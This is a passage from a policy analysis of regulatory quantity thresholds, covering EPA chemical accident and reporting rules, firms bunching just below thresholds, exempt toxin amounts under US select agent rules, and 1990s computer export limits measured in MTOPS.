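Enforcement is the larger weakness. A company above a threshold has to file a risk plan, so inspectors know that the site exists and what it holds. A company covered only by the general duty clause files nothing under the programme, and EPA may first learn of a problem from an accident. The clause very probably applied to the ammonium nitrate at West, and it did not prevent the explosion. It gives EPA a legal basis for acting against a careless owner below the threshold, but it does little to help EPA find the dangerous sites.

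### Changing the duties and keeping the numbers

Most of the accident-prevention quantities have stayed the same since 1994, but successive administrations have disagreed about what facilities that exceed them must do. The 2017 rules required some facilities to study safer technology and to hire outside auditors after an accident. EPA withdrew those requirements in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2019), arguing that it should improve compliance at the worst performers instead of burdening a larger group that was generally doing well. The 2024 rules restored many of them.

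EPA announced in March 2025 that it was reconsidering the 2024 rules, and the following February it proposed a replacement in its *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026). The law firm Holland & Knight calls the proposal a near-complete reversal. Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) counts 14 substantive issues and describes an effort to bring EPA's requirements closer to OSHA's. EPA expects savings of roughly $240 million a year. Changes like these can matter more to a company just above a threshold than a change in the threshold itself.

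A 2024 rule under the Clean Water Act also uses reportable quantities to determine which facilities near water must plan for their worst possible spill. It covers only those holding at least 1,000 times the reportable quantity of a listed substance, so the threshold for chlorine is 10,000 pounds. Raising a reportable quantity to reduce unnecessary phone calls could therefore also exempt some facilities from planning. Carter (2026) reports in *EPA Spill Rule* that EPA has postponed the deadline for these plans from June 2027 to June 2030, in a change that takes effect on 14 December 2026.

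## Firms that stay just below the line

A single plant with 9,900 pounds of ammonia proves little about the effect of a 10,000-pound threshold, just as two missiles with ranges slightly under 300 kilometres proved little about the effect of the missile limit. But there are enough chemical plants to count how many fall on each side of a threshold.

### How to measure bunching

Economists developed the method largely to study taxes. They count the firms in each size band, then estimate how many each band would contain if there were no threshold. To make that estimate, they fit a smooth curve to the bands farther from the line and use it to fill in the bands close to the line. If firms are bunching, there will be more of them just below the line than estimated. If they shrank to get there, a similar number of firms should be missing just above it.

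The gap appears because the duty begins all at once. Suppose a safety programme costs $50,000 a year and is required once a firm stores 10,000 pounds. A firm that goes from 9,999 pounds to 10,000 pays $50,000 a year for one extra pound of storage. It does better to stay below the threshold, or to go far enough above it that the extra storage earns the money back.

The counts below are invented.

| Pounds on site | Firms expected without the threshold | Firms observed | Difference |
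|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000–7,999 | 60 | 61 | +1 |
| 8,000–8,999 | 56 | 55 | −1 |
| 9,000–9,999 | 52 | 88 | +36 |
| 10,000–10,999 | 48 | 20 | −28 |
| 11,000–11,999 | 45 | 37 | −8 |
| 12,000–12,999 | 42 | 42 | 0 |

The band just below the line has 36 more firms than expected, and the two bands above it have 36 fewer. The simplest explanation is that 36 firms cut their stocks to stay below the line. That would be about 39 percent of the 93 firms that would have held between 10,000 and 12,000 pounds without the threshold. If the shortfall above the line were much larger than the excess below it, some of the missing firms would probably have closed or stopped holding the chemical.

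The "expected" column is the weak point, because nobody can observe its figures and they change with the number of bands the economist sets aside. Thresholds also tend to be round numbers, which firms may favour for other reasons, such as standard tank sizes. The best check is to find places where the same rule has a different threshold and see whether the cluster moves.

### Air pollution permits

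The US Clean Air Act allows that check. It covers air emissions, not stored chemicals, but it has the right kind of threshold and unusually good records. In their September 2025 slides, *Size-Based Environmental Regulation*, Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker analyse permits for 46,348 facilities in nine states. The permits run from the 1990s to the 2020s and give 426,968 observations, each covering one facility in one year. About half come from Illinois.

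A plant is a "major source" if its *potential to emit* a pollutant reaches 100 tons a year. The threshold is 25 tons in areas with extreme air pollution and 10 tons in California's South Coast district. Potential to emit is an engineering estimate of what the plant could release under its permit, given its design, pollution controls and any limit on operating hours. Major sources must meet tighter standards and renew their permits more often, and in polluted areas they must also buy offsets for their emissions.

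Plants cluster just below all three lines. This is strong evidence that the rule causes the clustering, because a preference for round numbers or a standard boiler size would not produce a cluster at 25 tons in one area and at 100 in another. Plants above the line also score about half a standard deviation higher on an index of regulators' attention, which combines inspections, violations and penalties.

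Ozaltun and colleagues then fit an economic model to the data to estimate the width of the gap. They find that major status is worth the cost only for plants with a potential to emit of at least about 124 tons, with a standard error of 1.6. A plant that would otherwise run as a major source at 110 tons does better by cutting to 100. Some permits still fall between 100 and 124 tons, which the model accounts for by assuming that plants typically miss their intended figure by about 8 percent.

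In September 2025 it was still unknown whether the public gains from this, because the welfare results had not yet been released from the secure Census centre that holds some of the data. The results were to compare the present rule with several alternatives, including treating every plant as major, treating every plant as minor, and moving the line to where it would do the most good.

There is some reason for doubt, because plants near the line actually emit only about a fifth of their potential. A plant that runs one shift could therefore lower its potential to emit, without changing its actual emissions, by accepting a legal limit on night work it never planned to do. According to the slides, potential to emit is hard, but not impossible, to manipulate.

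### Chemicals that disappear from the record

Direct tests of this kind are scarce for the Toxics Release Inventory and for EPA's accident-prevention programme, because plants below the threshold do not have to file. The inventory is also hard to test because its thresholds depend on how much of a chemical a plant makes, processes or uses, but the federal form covers only releases and waste. When a chemical drops off a plant's report, the plant may have stopped using it or may have cut its use from 10,500 pounds to 9,500.

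A 1989 Massachusetts law also requires facilities to report how much of each chemical they use, and the form includes an optional question for facilities that stop reporting a chemical. *What do we really know?* (Bennear, 2008) uses these records to estimate how much of the apparent fall in toxic releases came from facilities that had dropped below the threshold. An earlier workshop version, published in EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), describes the method in detail.

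Between 1990 and 1999, facilities reported a chemical one year and not the next in 3,758 cases. They gave a reason in about a third of these cases. Two-thirds of those reasons were that the facility still used the chemical but in an amount below the threshold, and only about a fifth were that it had stopped using the chemical or replaced it. Bennear predicted that the facility had also fallen below the threshold in 72 percent of the unexplained cases, based on its industry, its past releases and how far above the threshold it had been.

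Nobody knows how much these facilities released after they stopped reporting, so Bennear tried three assumptions. The first is that they released nothing, which is how the official totals in effect count them. The second is that each facility kept releasing its last reported amount indefinitely. The third falls between these and is that each facility's releases declined at the average rate for facilities that still reported.

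| Assumed releases after a facility drops below the threshold | Fall in on-site releases, 1991–1999 | Fall in all releases, including waste sent elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 71% | 54% |
| Declining at the average rate | 65% | 36% |
| Unchanged for ever | 38% | 31% |

The study's best-known result, that at most 40 percent of the decline may be artificial, comes from comparing the first and last rows. Counting only the facilities that gave slipping below the threshold as their reason lowers that maximum to about 15 percent for all releases and 17 percent for on-site ones. The assumption of unchanged releases has some support, since facilities that later came back above the threshold released slightly more, on average, than when they had left. But facilities that hover around the threshold are probably a poor guide to those that stay below it for good.

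Under all three assumptions, releases in Massachusetts fell between 1991 and 1999. Comparisons between facilities are much less reliable. When Bennear sorted facilities into four groups by their releases, up to 45 percent were in the wrong group. Up to two-thirds of those in the cleanest group belonged in a dirtier one, so an inspector who used the rankings to decide which facilities to skip would often skip the wrong ones.

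The study provides little evidence about motive. A facility that uses 5 percent less of a chemical each year will eventually fall below 10,000 pounds without anyone thinking about the law, and the facilities closest to the threshold will cross it first. Bennear would have needed counts of facilities below the threshold to distinguish these facilities from those that aimed for 9,900 pounds, but Massachusetts does not collect those counts.

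The result also can't be carried over to the whole country, because facilities in Massachusetts reported average releases of about 23,000 pounds, against 166,000 elsewhere. When the federal reporting threshold for lead fell to 100 pounds, the number of facilities reporting lead rose from 1,997 to 8,444, but reported releases rose only from 374 million pounds to 443 million. About half of that increase came from facilities that had not reported lead the year before. This suggests that the inventory had been missing most of the users but only a fairly small part of the lead. In Texas, De Silva, Hubbard and Schiller (2016), in *Entry and Exit Patterns of “Toxic” Firms*, found a much larger effect, with six times as many lead reports and more than four times the reported weight. Neither comparison shows how many of the newly reporting facilities had deliberately stayed below the old threshold.

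Bennear suggested adding the Massachusetts question to the federal form, or removing the thresholds altogether. John Dombrowski, a manager of the inventory at EPA, told the workshop that his staff had also noticed facilities "popping in and out of reporting" and wondered what they released in the years between. He said of the two proposals, "that's not going to happen". EPA was then considering raising thresholds to cut paperwork. Massachusetts, by contrast, has lowered its thresholds for the worst substances. Massachusetts General Laws' *Threshold Amounts for Toxic or Hazardous Substances* (2021) sets the limit for making or processing a "higher hazard substance" at 1,000 pounds a year, compared with 25,000 for others.

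### Cutting, splitting and misreporting

A firm can get below a threshold by reducing the hazard, by dividing its stock into lots that each fall below it, or by reporting a false figure. A count of firms below the threshold does not distinguish among these cases.

Regulators openly encourage firms to make real cuts in the hazardous material they hold. Facilities in EPA's accident-prevention programme must estimate their worst possible release, which is normally the largest amount a single vessel or pipe can hold. EPA's *Administrative controls considered when determining worst-case release quantity* explains that a facility may use a lower figure if it has a procedure that limits the contents, such as keeping a tank half full. EPA allows this because such procedures have proved reliable and it wants more facilities to adopt them. The facility must still count anything it might add to the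 tank in an emergency.

Splitting is also legal in some circumstances. OSHA's *29 CFR 1910.119, Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals* (1994), a directive to the agency's inspectors, addressed employers who divide a stock of ammonia into smaller lots and store them in different places. The process safety standard would not apply if each lot was below the threshold and a release from one could not cause or add to a release from another. An appendix to the standard itself suggests that employers who cannot reduce their stock disperse it. The directive also accepted ordering smaller shipments more often.

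It is less clear how far apart the lots must be. OSHA knew of no standard way to calculate a safe distance and left inspectors to judge each case by the chemicals, the quantities and the layout of the site. Vague aggregation rules can also fail when a citation is challenged. The standard applies to chemicals "on site in one location", and in 2006 the commission that reviews OSHA's citations threw some out because OSHA had never authoritatively explained that phrase. OSHA published an official interpretation the following year (OSHA, 2007).

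In January 2024 OSHA replaced the 1994 directive. Alaska Department of Labor and Workforce Development's *Compliance Directive for the Process Safety Management Of Highly Hazardous Chemicals standard* (2024) reproduces the new text, which applies the aggregation rule to a warehouse full of aerosol cans. Each can holds only a few ounces of flammable gas, but a fire in one could spread to the rest, so the employer must count the gas in all of them together. If each can held four ounces, 40,000 cans would reach the 10,000-pound threshold. An employer who wants to stay below the threshold must also be ready to show that the stock never reaches it, even for a day. However, employers do not have to register with OSHA whether they are above the threshold or below it, so an inspector may never check.

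Misreporting is the hardest of the three to detect, and the evidence about it is indirect. Moulton, Sanders and Wentland (2018), in *Toxic Assets*, note that facilities often estimate their releases from production levels and that EPA does not regularly check the reports against true releases. They cite de Marchi and Hamilton, who found that changes in reported emissions often failed to match changes at nearby air monitors. In many kinds of real data, about 30 percent of numbers begin with a 1, and higher first digits are progressively rarer. Some of the reported figures broke this pattern, which may mean they were false, but they may equally have been honest guesses made by rule of thumb. These figures also measure releases, whereas a plant that wanted to stay out of the inventory would have to understate how much it used.

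### When staying below the line is a good result

Under accident rules, whether neighbours are safer when a firm drops below the line depends largely on how much it cuts its stock. A plant that goes from 40,000 pounds of ammonia to 9,900 reduces its largest possible release by three-quarters, and its neighbours are very likely safer even without the safety programme it no longer has to run. A plant that goes from 10,500 pounds to 9,900 escapes the same programme with a reduction of only 6 percent. Its neighbours are worse off unless the programme would have lowered the risk by less than that. Firms that start just above the line give up the least by going under it, so most of the firms bunched below it probably made small cuts like the second plant's.

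Bunching is therefore a bad sign under a rule whose duties increase in one large step. Graded duties like those for nuclear material weaken the incentive to stay just below a line, and the general duty clause still binds the plant at 9,900 pounds. Air permits are harder to judge. A plant that comes down to 100 tons instead of running as a major source at 120 cuts its potential emissions by a sixth, which may be worth having, but it also avoids the tighter standards. The net effect depends on how much those standards would have cut its actual emissions.

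Under a reporting rule, a firm just above the threshold can stop reporting entirely by making a small cut. If a plant reduces its use of a chemical by about a tenth, from 10,500 pounds to 9,500, its reported releases of that chemical in the release inventory fall to zero. The inventory benefits the public by providing information, so this loss is a failure even if everyone involved is honest.

Splitting a stock is useful if the lots really are separate, because it limits how much can escape in one accident. It does not make accidents rarer, and it may make small ones more common, since four tanks have more valves and joints than one. US regulators accept this trade-off by counting each process separately, which seems reasonable for a gas like chlorine, since a large cloud can reach people far outside the site. If the lots are so close together that one fire could destroy them all, splitting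 changes the paperwork without reducing how much could escape.

OSHA's advice to order smaller shipments does not mention that they move part of the risk from storage to delivery. A plant that uses 240,000 pounds of ammonia a year needs 20 deliveries of 12,000 pounds or 40 of 6,000. With the smaller loads, the tank on site is safer because it holds less, but there are twice as many truck journeys and hose connections, and the chance of an accident on each is probably about the same. If a 12,000-pound spill does exactly twice the harm of a 6,000-pound spill, the delivery risk is unchanged and the plant is safer overall. If only the larger spill would send a cloud as far as a school, small loads are better still. If the person most likely to be hurt is the worker holding the hose, who is in danger from a spill of either size, doubling the deliveries could nearly double the injuries. The stored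 quantity falls in all three cases, so a regulator would need to look at the deliveries as well as the tank to know which one applies.

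## Toxin amounts exempt from US select agent rules

Under the US select agent rules, the threshold for a toxin such as ricin applies to the total amount one person controls. A university therefore does not have to register with the government if each of its scientists stays within a set number of milligrams, however many scientists it employs. Under the US chemical accident rules, the threshold applies to the total amount in each process, because a single accident could release all of it.

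### A list of germs and toxins

*Select agents* are viruses, bacteria and other organisms that the US government has listed because they could severely threaten public health or farming. The list also includes toxins, which are poisons that living things make. Federal rules from 1997 covered only shipments. In 2002, after the previous year's anthrax attacks, Congress passed a law extending control to possession and use. *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (Federal Register, 2002) contains the first rules under that law.

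The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the Federal Select Agent Program. A laboratory that holds a listed agent must register, have everyone with access vetted, write plans for security, safety and emergencies, and accept inspections. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents, classed as *Tier 1*, have extra duties. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the CDC's parent, writes the rules for agents and toxins that threaten people. It must review its list at least every two years, according to the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024). The program is fairly small, as HHS's cost estimates in the Federal Register (2017) imply that about 240 institutions were registered.

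The current regulation, the eCFR's *HHS select agents and toxins*, has 36 entries, of which nine are toxins and the rest are viruses and bacteria. All nine toxins have an exempt amount, but none of the viruses or bacteria do. Unlike them, a toxin does not multiply, so a small amount cannot grow into a larger one.

### How the exempt amounts work

The exempt amounts range from 1 milligram, for botulinum neurotoxins, to 10,000 milligrams because the toxins differ in potency. HHS has revised the amounts twice.

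| Toxin | Before 2017 | From February 2017 | From January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulinum neurotoxins | 0.5 mg | 1 mg | 1 mg |
| Ricin | 100 mg | 1,000 mg | 1,000 mg |
| Conotoxins | 100 mg | 100 mg | 200 mg |

As in the chemical accident programme, the limit applies to the largest amount a holder has at any time, not the average. Each toxin has its own limit. Europe's chemical rules include a formula for adding different substances together, but this regulation does not.

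The exemption is open only to certain holders. It first covered *principal investigators*, the scientists an institution puts in charge of a project. In 2005 HHS added treating physicians, veterinarians, and commercial manufacturers and distributors. The restriction is useful because it gives a supplier something definite to check before sending a toxin to anyone. It otherwise looks unnecessary, since HHS wrote in 2005 that amounts below the limits were not a severe threat whoever held them.

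An investigator with an exempt amount of a toxin does not have to register, but one with slightly more must register, undergo vetting and inspections, and prepare plans. Exceeding the limit for botulinum neurotoxin brings even more duties because it is in Tier 1. The categories for guarding nuclear material, by contrast, add duties gradually.

Getting out of the requirements by reducing stock is harder here than in the chemical programmes. Since 2017 the regulation has stated that an institution must meet every requirement for each toxin on its registration, regardless of how much it has, so a registered laboratory can't drop the duties in a week when its stock is low.

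### The reasons for the numbers

Some commenters objected to exempt amounts from the start. In 2002, three wanted HHS to list toxins regardless of amount. HHS replied that the law covers toxins with the potential to pose a severe threat to public health, and that small amounts do not meet that test. Another commenter thought the limits were too low and ignored differences in toxicity. HHS pointed out that it had set different limits for different toxins to account for those differences.

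The Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2005) explains that HHS based each amount on the toxin's potency and on how much someone could hold without endangering public safety or raising concern about a weapon with widespread effects. HHS relied on expert judgement and published no formula like the one EPA uses for chemical spills. It also argued that regulating such small quantities would put an unreasonable burden on the public.

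An exempt amount might therefore still injure or kill someone, because the test is whether it could cause harm on a large scale. Releases below EPA's reportable quantities are not necessarily harmless either.

In 2017 HHS raised the limits for eight of the nine toxins. The increases ranged from twofold to twentyfold, and four limits, including ricin's, rose tenfold. HHS based the new limits on modelling by the Department of Homeland Security, which estimated the number of people that releases of different sizes might harm. EPA, which had hundreds of substances to cover, had declined to do similar modelling for chemical spills.

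Ten comments supported the increase, three opposed it, and two more objected to the change for ricin. Those two feared that laboratory workers would face more risk and that people with bad intentions could obtain larger amounts. HHS rejected the first concern and conceded the second, but did not believe the new amounts posed a severe threat to public health.

Another comment asked HHS to consider how much toxin researchers need. HHS declined because a small academic laboratory and a developer of detection tests have very different needs. This seems right, since a limit based on need would rise whenever research expanded, even if the toxin remained just as dangerous.

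The second revision was much narrower. HHS doubled the limit for conotoxins because they are about as lethal as other listed toxins that had much higher limits (Federal Register, 2024). All eight comments supported the change. It took effect on 16 January 2025, almost five years after HHS opened that round of review with a call for comments in March 2020. HHS left a set of changes to how the programme operates for a later rule. By mid-August 2026, it had not amended the exempt amounts again.

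### Counting by investigator

The Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Toxin Guidance* states that the limit "pertains to the PI [principal investigator] and not the entity". A university must therefore register if a single investigator holds just over the limit, but need not if ten investigators each hold nine-tenths of it, even though their combined holdings are nine times the limit.

There are reasons to count toxin by scientist rather than by institution. One commenter on the December 2002 rules thought it made no sense to apply cumulative toxin limits to a whole university when its laboratories might be hundreds of miles apart. Counting by scientist also fits fairly well if the worry is that a scientist might misuse toxin from their own laboratory, because the relevant quantity is then the amount that scientist controls.

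A per-investigator limit is poorly suited to other dangers, since a thief with access to a whole building could take toxin from several investigators, and colleagues could act together. The low thresholds for guarding plutonium account for the possibility of thefts from several places, but HHS's published reasons for the toxin limits seem to consider only one exempt amount at a time. Raising a limit tenfold also lets a building full of exempt investigators hold ten times as much toxin in total, and the 2017 rule does not discuss that total.

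The programme does prevent the simplest kind of splitting. Toxin that an investigator gives to an assistant still counts toward the investigator's total, because the investigator supervises the assistant and keeps control of the toxin. If their combined amount exceeds the limit, the institution must register both their rooms. If one investigator gives toxin to another who then exceeds the limit, the recipient and the institution are both in violation.

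Counting by institution would catch the ten investigators, but it would also make a large university register because of many small stocks that are never brought together. An intermediate rule could count by building or shared storeroom, much as the US chemical rules group vessels that one accident could involve. Inspectors would then have the same trouble OSHA had in deciding how far apart two stocks must be to count separately.

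### Checks below the limit

A commenter on the December 2002 rules opposed any exemption for botulinum neurotoxin, partly because a front organisation might stockpile it through separate exempt orders. HHS replied in 2005 that it had to balance oversight against the needs of research, and that the commenter's estimate of the harm one exempt amount could do assumed ideal conditions. HHS did not address the concern about stockpiling.

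The Federal Select Agent Program later required anyone who transfers an exempt amount to use due diligence to establish that the recipient has a legitimate need for it, such as research. Its *Due Diligence FAQ's* (2013) attributes this requirement to the concern that someone might stockpile toxins through repeated orders below the limit. Senders must also report suspicious activity and suspected violations of federal law.

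In 2017 HHS made the record-keeping rule more specific, and senders must now document the recipient's identity, the amount of toxin transferred and the recipient's stated need for it. Senders don't have to fill in a federal form, but HHS can inspect their records without notice. The duty applies to both registered and unregistered senders, as the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* confirms, so it covers laboratories that otherwise have no dealings with the programme.

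The programme defines due diligence as the care that a reasonable and prudent person would take in the circumstances, "not measured by any absolute standard". It is thus a standard in the legal sense, attached to a rule with a precise number. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Toxin Guidance* on due diligence shows where the number stops being enough:

| Proposed transfer to one recipient | May it go as an exempt amount? |
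|---|---|
| Three vials in one package, together over the limit | No |
| Three packages on the same day, together over the limit | No |
| A second exempt amount a week after the first, which the recipient reports having used up | It depends on the sender's judgement |

The first two cases require only adding up amounts. In the third, the recipient may be within the limit, but the sender cannot see what is left in the recipient's laboratory and must decide whether to believe the recipient's explanation. EPA's rule on chemical spills avoids this problem by adding up releases over a fixed 24-hour period. A fixed period would work less well for toxins, since an investigator's stock can build up over any length of time.

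If the amount of toxin in a shipment is unknown, the exemption does not apply, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Regulatory Interpretation* (2019). The rule on spilled xylenes likewise puts the burden on a company that does not know what is in its mixture.

The section that creates the exemption does not separately ban stockpiling, so the limit has to prevent it by capping the total amount an investigator controls at any time. Its weakness is that the people best placed to notice a growing stock are private senders, who keep their own records and use their own judgement. A central record of exempt transfers would let officials total the amounts each investigator receives, but it would also bring back some of the paperwork that HHS created the exemption to avoid.

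Some institutions add their own controls. The University of Pennsylvania's safety office applies its transfer rule to any amount of a listed toxin to help its scientists comply with the federal duty (Penn EHRS, 2018).

Official inspections have found weaknesses in registered laboratories. HHS reported in 2017 that at some of them, people without federal approval controlled the central system for locks and keycards and could let others in without the knowledge of the official responsible for compliance. Such findings reveal little about exempt holders, who do not register. For the same reason, registration records cannot show whether investigators tend to hold amounts just below the limits.

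### Why living agents have no exempt amount

A weight limit suits a toxin because the weight rises only when someone adds more. An investigator who receives 50 milligrams and uses 20 has at most 30 left, and an inspector can check that against the records. Organisms can't be tracked this way because they reproduce. A single microbe that doubled every hour would become nearly 17 million in a day, so a laboratory that met a limit one morning could exceed it by the next without obtaining any more of the organism.

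An amount threshold makes sense only for things that cannot reproduce or be copied, such as chlorine and enriched uranium. Bacteria reproduce, and anyone who has the file containing a trained AI model's weights can duplicate it.

HHS exempts some organisms, but for reasons other than quantity. Dead organisms are exempt, and HHS can exclude a weakened strain, which returns to the list if anyone restores its virulence. Diagnostic laboratories may handle a listed organism in a patient's sample if, among other conditions, they destroy it or transfer it properly, generally within seven days of identifying it.

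That last exemption depends on being sure that the organisms are dead. In 2015 the Defense Department inadvertently sent out anthrax samples that were potentially still live, because the procedure for killing the bacteria had not fully worked. HHS responded by requiring laboratories to validate their procedures with tests for survivors. Many commenters asked whether the standard was complete sterility, a large enough reduction in numbers, or no survivors that a test could detect. HHS acknowledged that no test could prove complete sterility, and asked for a risk "as low as realistically possible". The safe number of surviving organisms is close to zero, and inspectors can't confirm that none survived, just as they can't reliably detect a few missing kilograms in a large plutonium plant.

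The same reasoning applies to genetic material. The programme regulates any amount of DNA that can direct the production of a listed toxin, even though small amounts of the toxin itself are exempt. The milligram limit on the toxin would be much weaker if the DNA for making it were unregulated.

In 2024, HHS decided to keep the bacteria that make botulinum neurotoxin in Tier 1. It had suggested moving them out while leaving the toxin there, because the bacteria do not normally cause disease themselves. Nine of the 14 comments supported the move and three opposed it. HHS agreed that the bacteria did not meet the Tier 1 standard on their own. It kept them there mainly because separate rules for the organism and its toxin would confuse laboratories and make compliance harder to assess, but it also noted that the organism has an inherent ability to produce the toxin.

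## Computer performance limits from the 1990s to 2006

The main US limit on computer exports rose from 195 to 190,000 units between February 1994 and December 2003, almost a thousandfold, as computers got faster. Regulators replaced the unit in 2006. By contrast, EPA has had little reason to change its threshold for chlorine, because a pound of chlorine is as dangerous now as it was in 1994.

High-performance computers could help a government simulate nuclear explosions, design missiles and aircraft, and break codes. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main manufacturers, agreed to coordinate sales to other countries. Johnston (1998) explains in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* that these controls worked at first because the machines were large, few existed, and buyers needed long-term support from the maker. By the late 1980s there were other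 ways to get similar performance.

### How MTOPS rated a computer

US regulators measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or *MTOPS*. The method in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), a Commerce Department rule, has three steps. An exporter first works out how fast each processor could do arithmetic at best. The next step adjusts for word length, which is the number of bits in each number the processor handles:

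rating = rate × (1/3 + word length / 96)

A 64-bit processor keeps its full rate, and a 32-bit processor keeps two-thirds of its rate. The last step adds the processors' ratings together. The fastest processor counts in full, and each of the others up to the 32nd counts for at most 75 percent of its rating. This cap falls in stages to 30 percent for processors beyond the 256th.

A machine with four processors of 1,000 MTOPS each would therefore rate 1,000 + 3 × 750 = 3,250 MTOPS. But the aggregation rule left out processors connected by a local area network. Four 1,000-MTOPS computers on such a network counted as separate machines, even if they worked on the same problem. Many office networks might have counted as supercomputers without this exclusion, but it later became the largest gap in the controls.

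### Four tiers of countries

From January 1996, the performance limit on exported computers depended on the destination. The Commerce Department sorted countries into four tiers by their relations with the United States and the risk that they would misuse a computer or pass it on.

| Tier | Examples | Limit without a licence in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada | None |
| 2 | South Korea, South Africa, most of South America | 10,000 MTOPS |
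| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea | Sales essentially prohibited |

Most of the argument was about Tier 3, where a computer of 5,000 MTOPS needed a licence only if the exporter judged the buyer to be military.

### The limits from 1994 to 2003

Accounts differ on whether the first big increase raised the threshold to 2,000 MTOPS or 1,500. The Clinton administration announced 2,000 in autumn 1993, but the February 1994 rule raised the threshold for a supercomputer from 195 to only 1,500. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, attribute the lower figure to Japan's protest that the United States had acted alone. Johnston attributes it to lobbying by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The rule supports the first explanation,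 since it refers to an agreement with the other supercomputer supplier and to continuing US efforts to obtain 2,000.

| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Supercomputers for any country except Japan |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Tier 3, civilian buyers |
| August 1999 | 12,300 | Tier 3, civilian buyers |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Tier 3, civilian buyers |
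| October 2000 | 28,000 | Tier 3, all ordinary buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Tier 3 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | Tier 3 |
| December 2003 | 190,000 | All countries except those under embargo or sanctions |

The limit for military buyers in Tier 3 stayed at 2,000 MTOPS until January 2000, when the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) raised it to 6,500. The distinction between military and civilian buyers had been based on a belief that eight-processor machines were harder to obtain or assemble than four-processor ones. The Bureau of Export Administration (2000) dropped the distinction because this was no longer true.

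The last two rows of the table have the same number but differ in legal effect. From March 2002, exporters could sell computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS to Tier 3 under a conditional licence exception. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003), from the same Commerce agency under a new name, describes a rise in the general control level from 28,000 to 190,000, below which exporters no longer needed the exception.

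For civilian buyers in Tier 3, the limit rose 27-fold in just over six years, equivalent to doubling about every 15 months. It did not change for the first three and a half years, then rose five times in 31 months.

Ordinary desktop computers improved more slowly than the limit rose. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers* put a 1999 desktop with Intel's Pentium III chip at about 1,300 MTOPS, and McLoughlin and Fergusson put most new desktops in 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000, so performance doubled every 19 to 27 months. The limit rose faster because regulators based it on the largest machines manufacturers were building from ordinary chips, and the number of chips in those machines was also growing. The 28,000 limit allowed for servers with eight processors, and the 190,000 limit for servers with 32.

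### The floor and the ceiling

The 1996 limits drew on *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study that the Commerce and Defense departments had commissioned from Stanford University. It set out a way to test whether any limit could work. The *floor* is the performance that a foreign buyer can get regardless of US rules, by buying a mass-market machine or assembling one. The *ceiling* is the performance that important military uses require. A limit is viable only between the two. If it is below the floor, it burdens sellers without stopping foreign buyers from getting that performance. It also has to stay below the ceiling to restrict the machines that those military uses require.

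Suppose a weapons designer needs a computer rated at 10,000 MTOPS, and anyone can buy one rated at 5,000. An export limit of 7,000 would work. If the performance of widely available computers doubles every 18 months, it reaches 20,000 after three years, and no limit will then work. A limit of 7,000 would be unenforceable, and raising it to 20,000 would make it enforceable but still let the designer buy a powerful enough computer.

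Military uses require widely varying amounts of computing power, so widely available computers became fast enough for them one at a time. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), less than a 1999 desktop. An export limit could no longer deny anyone that much computing power, but it could still restrict access to the much greater power that other military uses needed.

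The same group's 1998 follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, named three premises that export controls depend on, all of which must hold. The first, which corresponds to the ceiling, is that some important security problems require high-performance computers. The second, which corresponds to the floor, is that these computers have features that make control possible. The third is that countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to use them. The researchers asked US security agencies which countries had that ability, and got few answers.

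The ceiling was hard to measure. The 1998 study listed the machines on which people had run each military application, but a program that ran on a 20,000-MTOPS machine might also have run, more slowly, on a smaller one. The floor was much easier to observe because manufacturers announce their products.

### Sales to Russia and China

In February 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that his ministry had bought several American supercomputers for the Chelyabinsk-70 nuclear weapons laboratory. Silicon Graphics, a California company, had sold them in 1996 without a licence. Press reports rated them at about 4,500 MTOPS, above the limit for military buyers but below the limit for civilian ones. The company said Russian officials had told it the computers were for environmental science. But the laboratory's website described its work on nuclear explosives, and a Commerce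 Department handbook listed it as a weapons design facility.

A second weapons laboratory, Arzamas-16, obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licence requirement. After two years of negotiations, Russia moved them to a commercial computing centre in the same town.

In these cases the performance limit was clear, but exporters failed to establish who the buyer was. The policy relied on them to investigate, although they had the least reason to do so. Gary Milhollin, a critic of the policy, called it a "dishonor system", in which an exporter made money by not looking closely.

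According to Johnston, Chinese buyers got around the 2,000 MTOPS limit by buying computers of about 1,900 MTOPS and then adding circuit boards that raised their performance well above it. The rules required exporters to treat an upgrade as a controlled export if they knew it would take a machine past the limit, but a buyer could get the parts from someone who did not know.

### Clusters of ordinary machines

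Buyers soon had no need to upgrade a single computer, because they could link ordinary computers into a *cluster*, which shares out the parts of one problem over a network. In *Export Controls* (2000), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found the controls ineffective, mainly because of clusters. By May 1999 people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. That was two and a half times the Tier 3 limit announced in August 2000, and no component needed a licence. One such cluster was at a research centre in India, a Tier 3 country.

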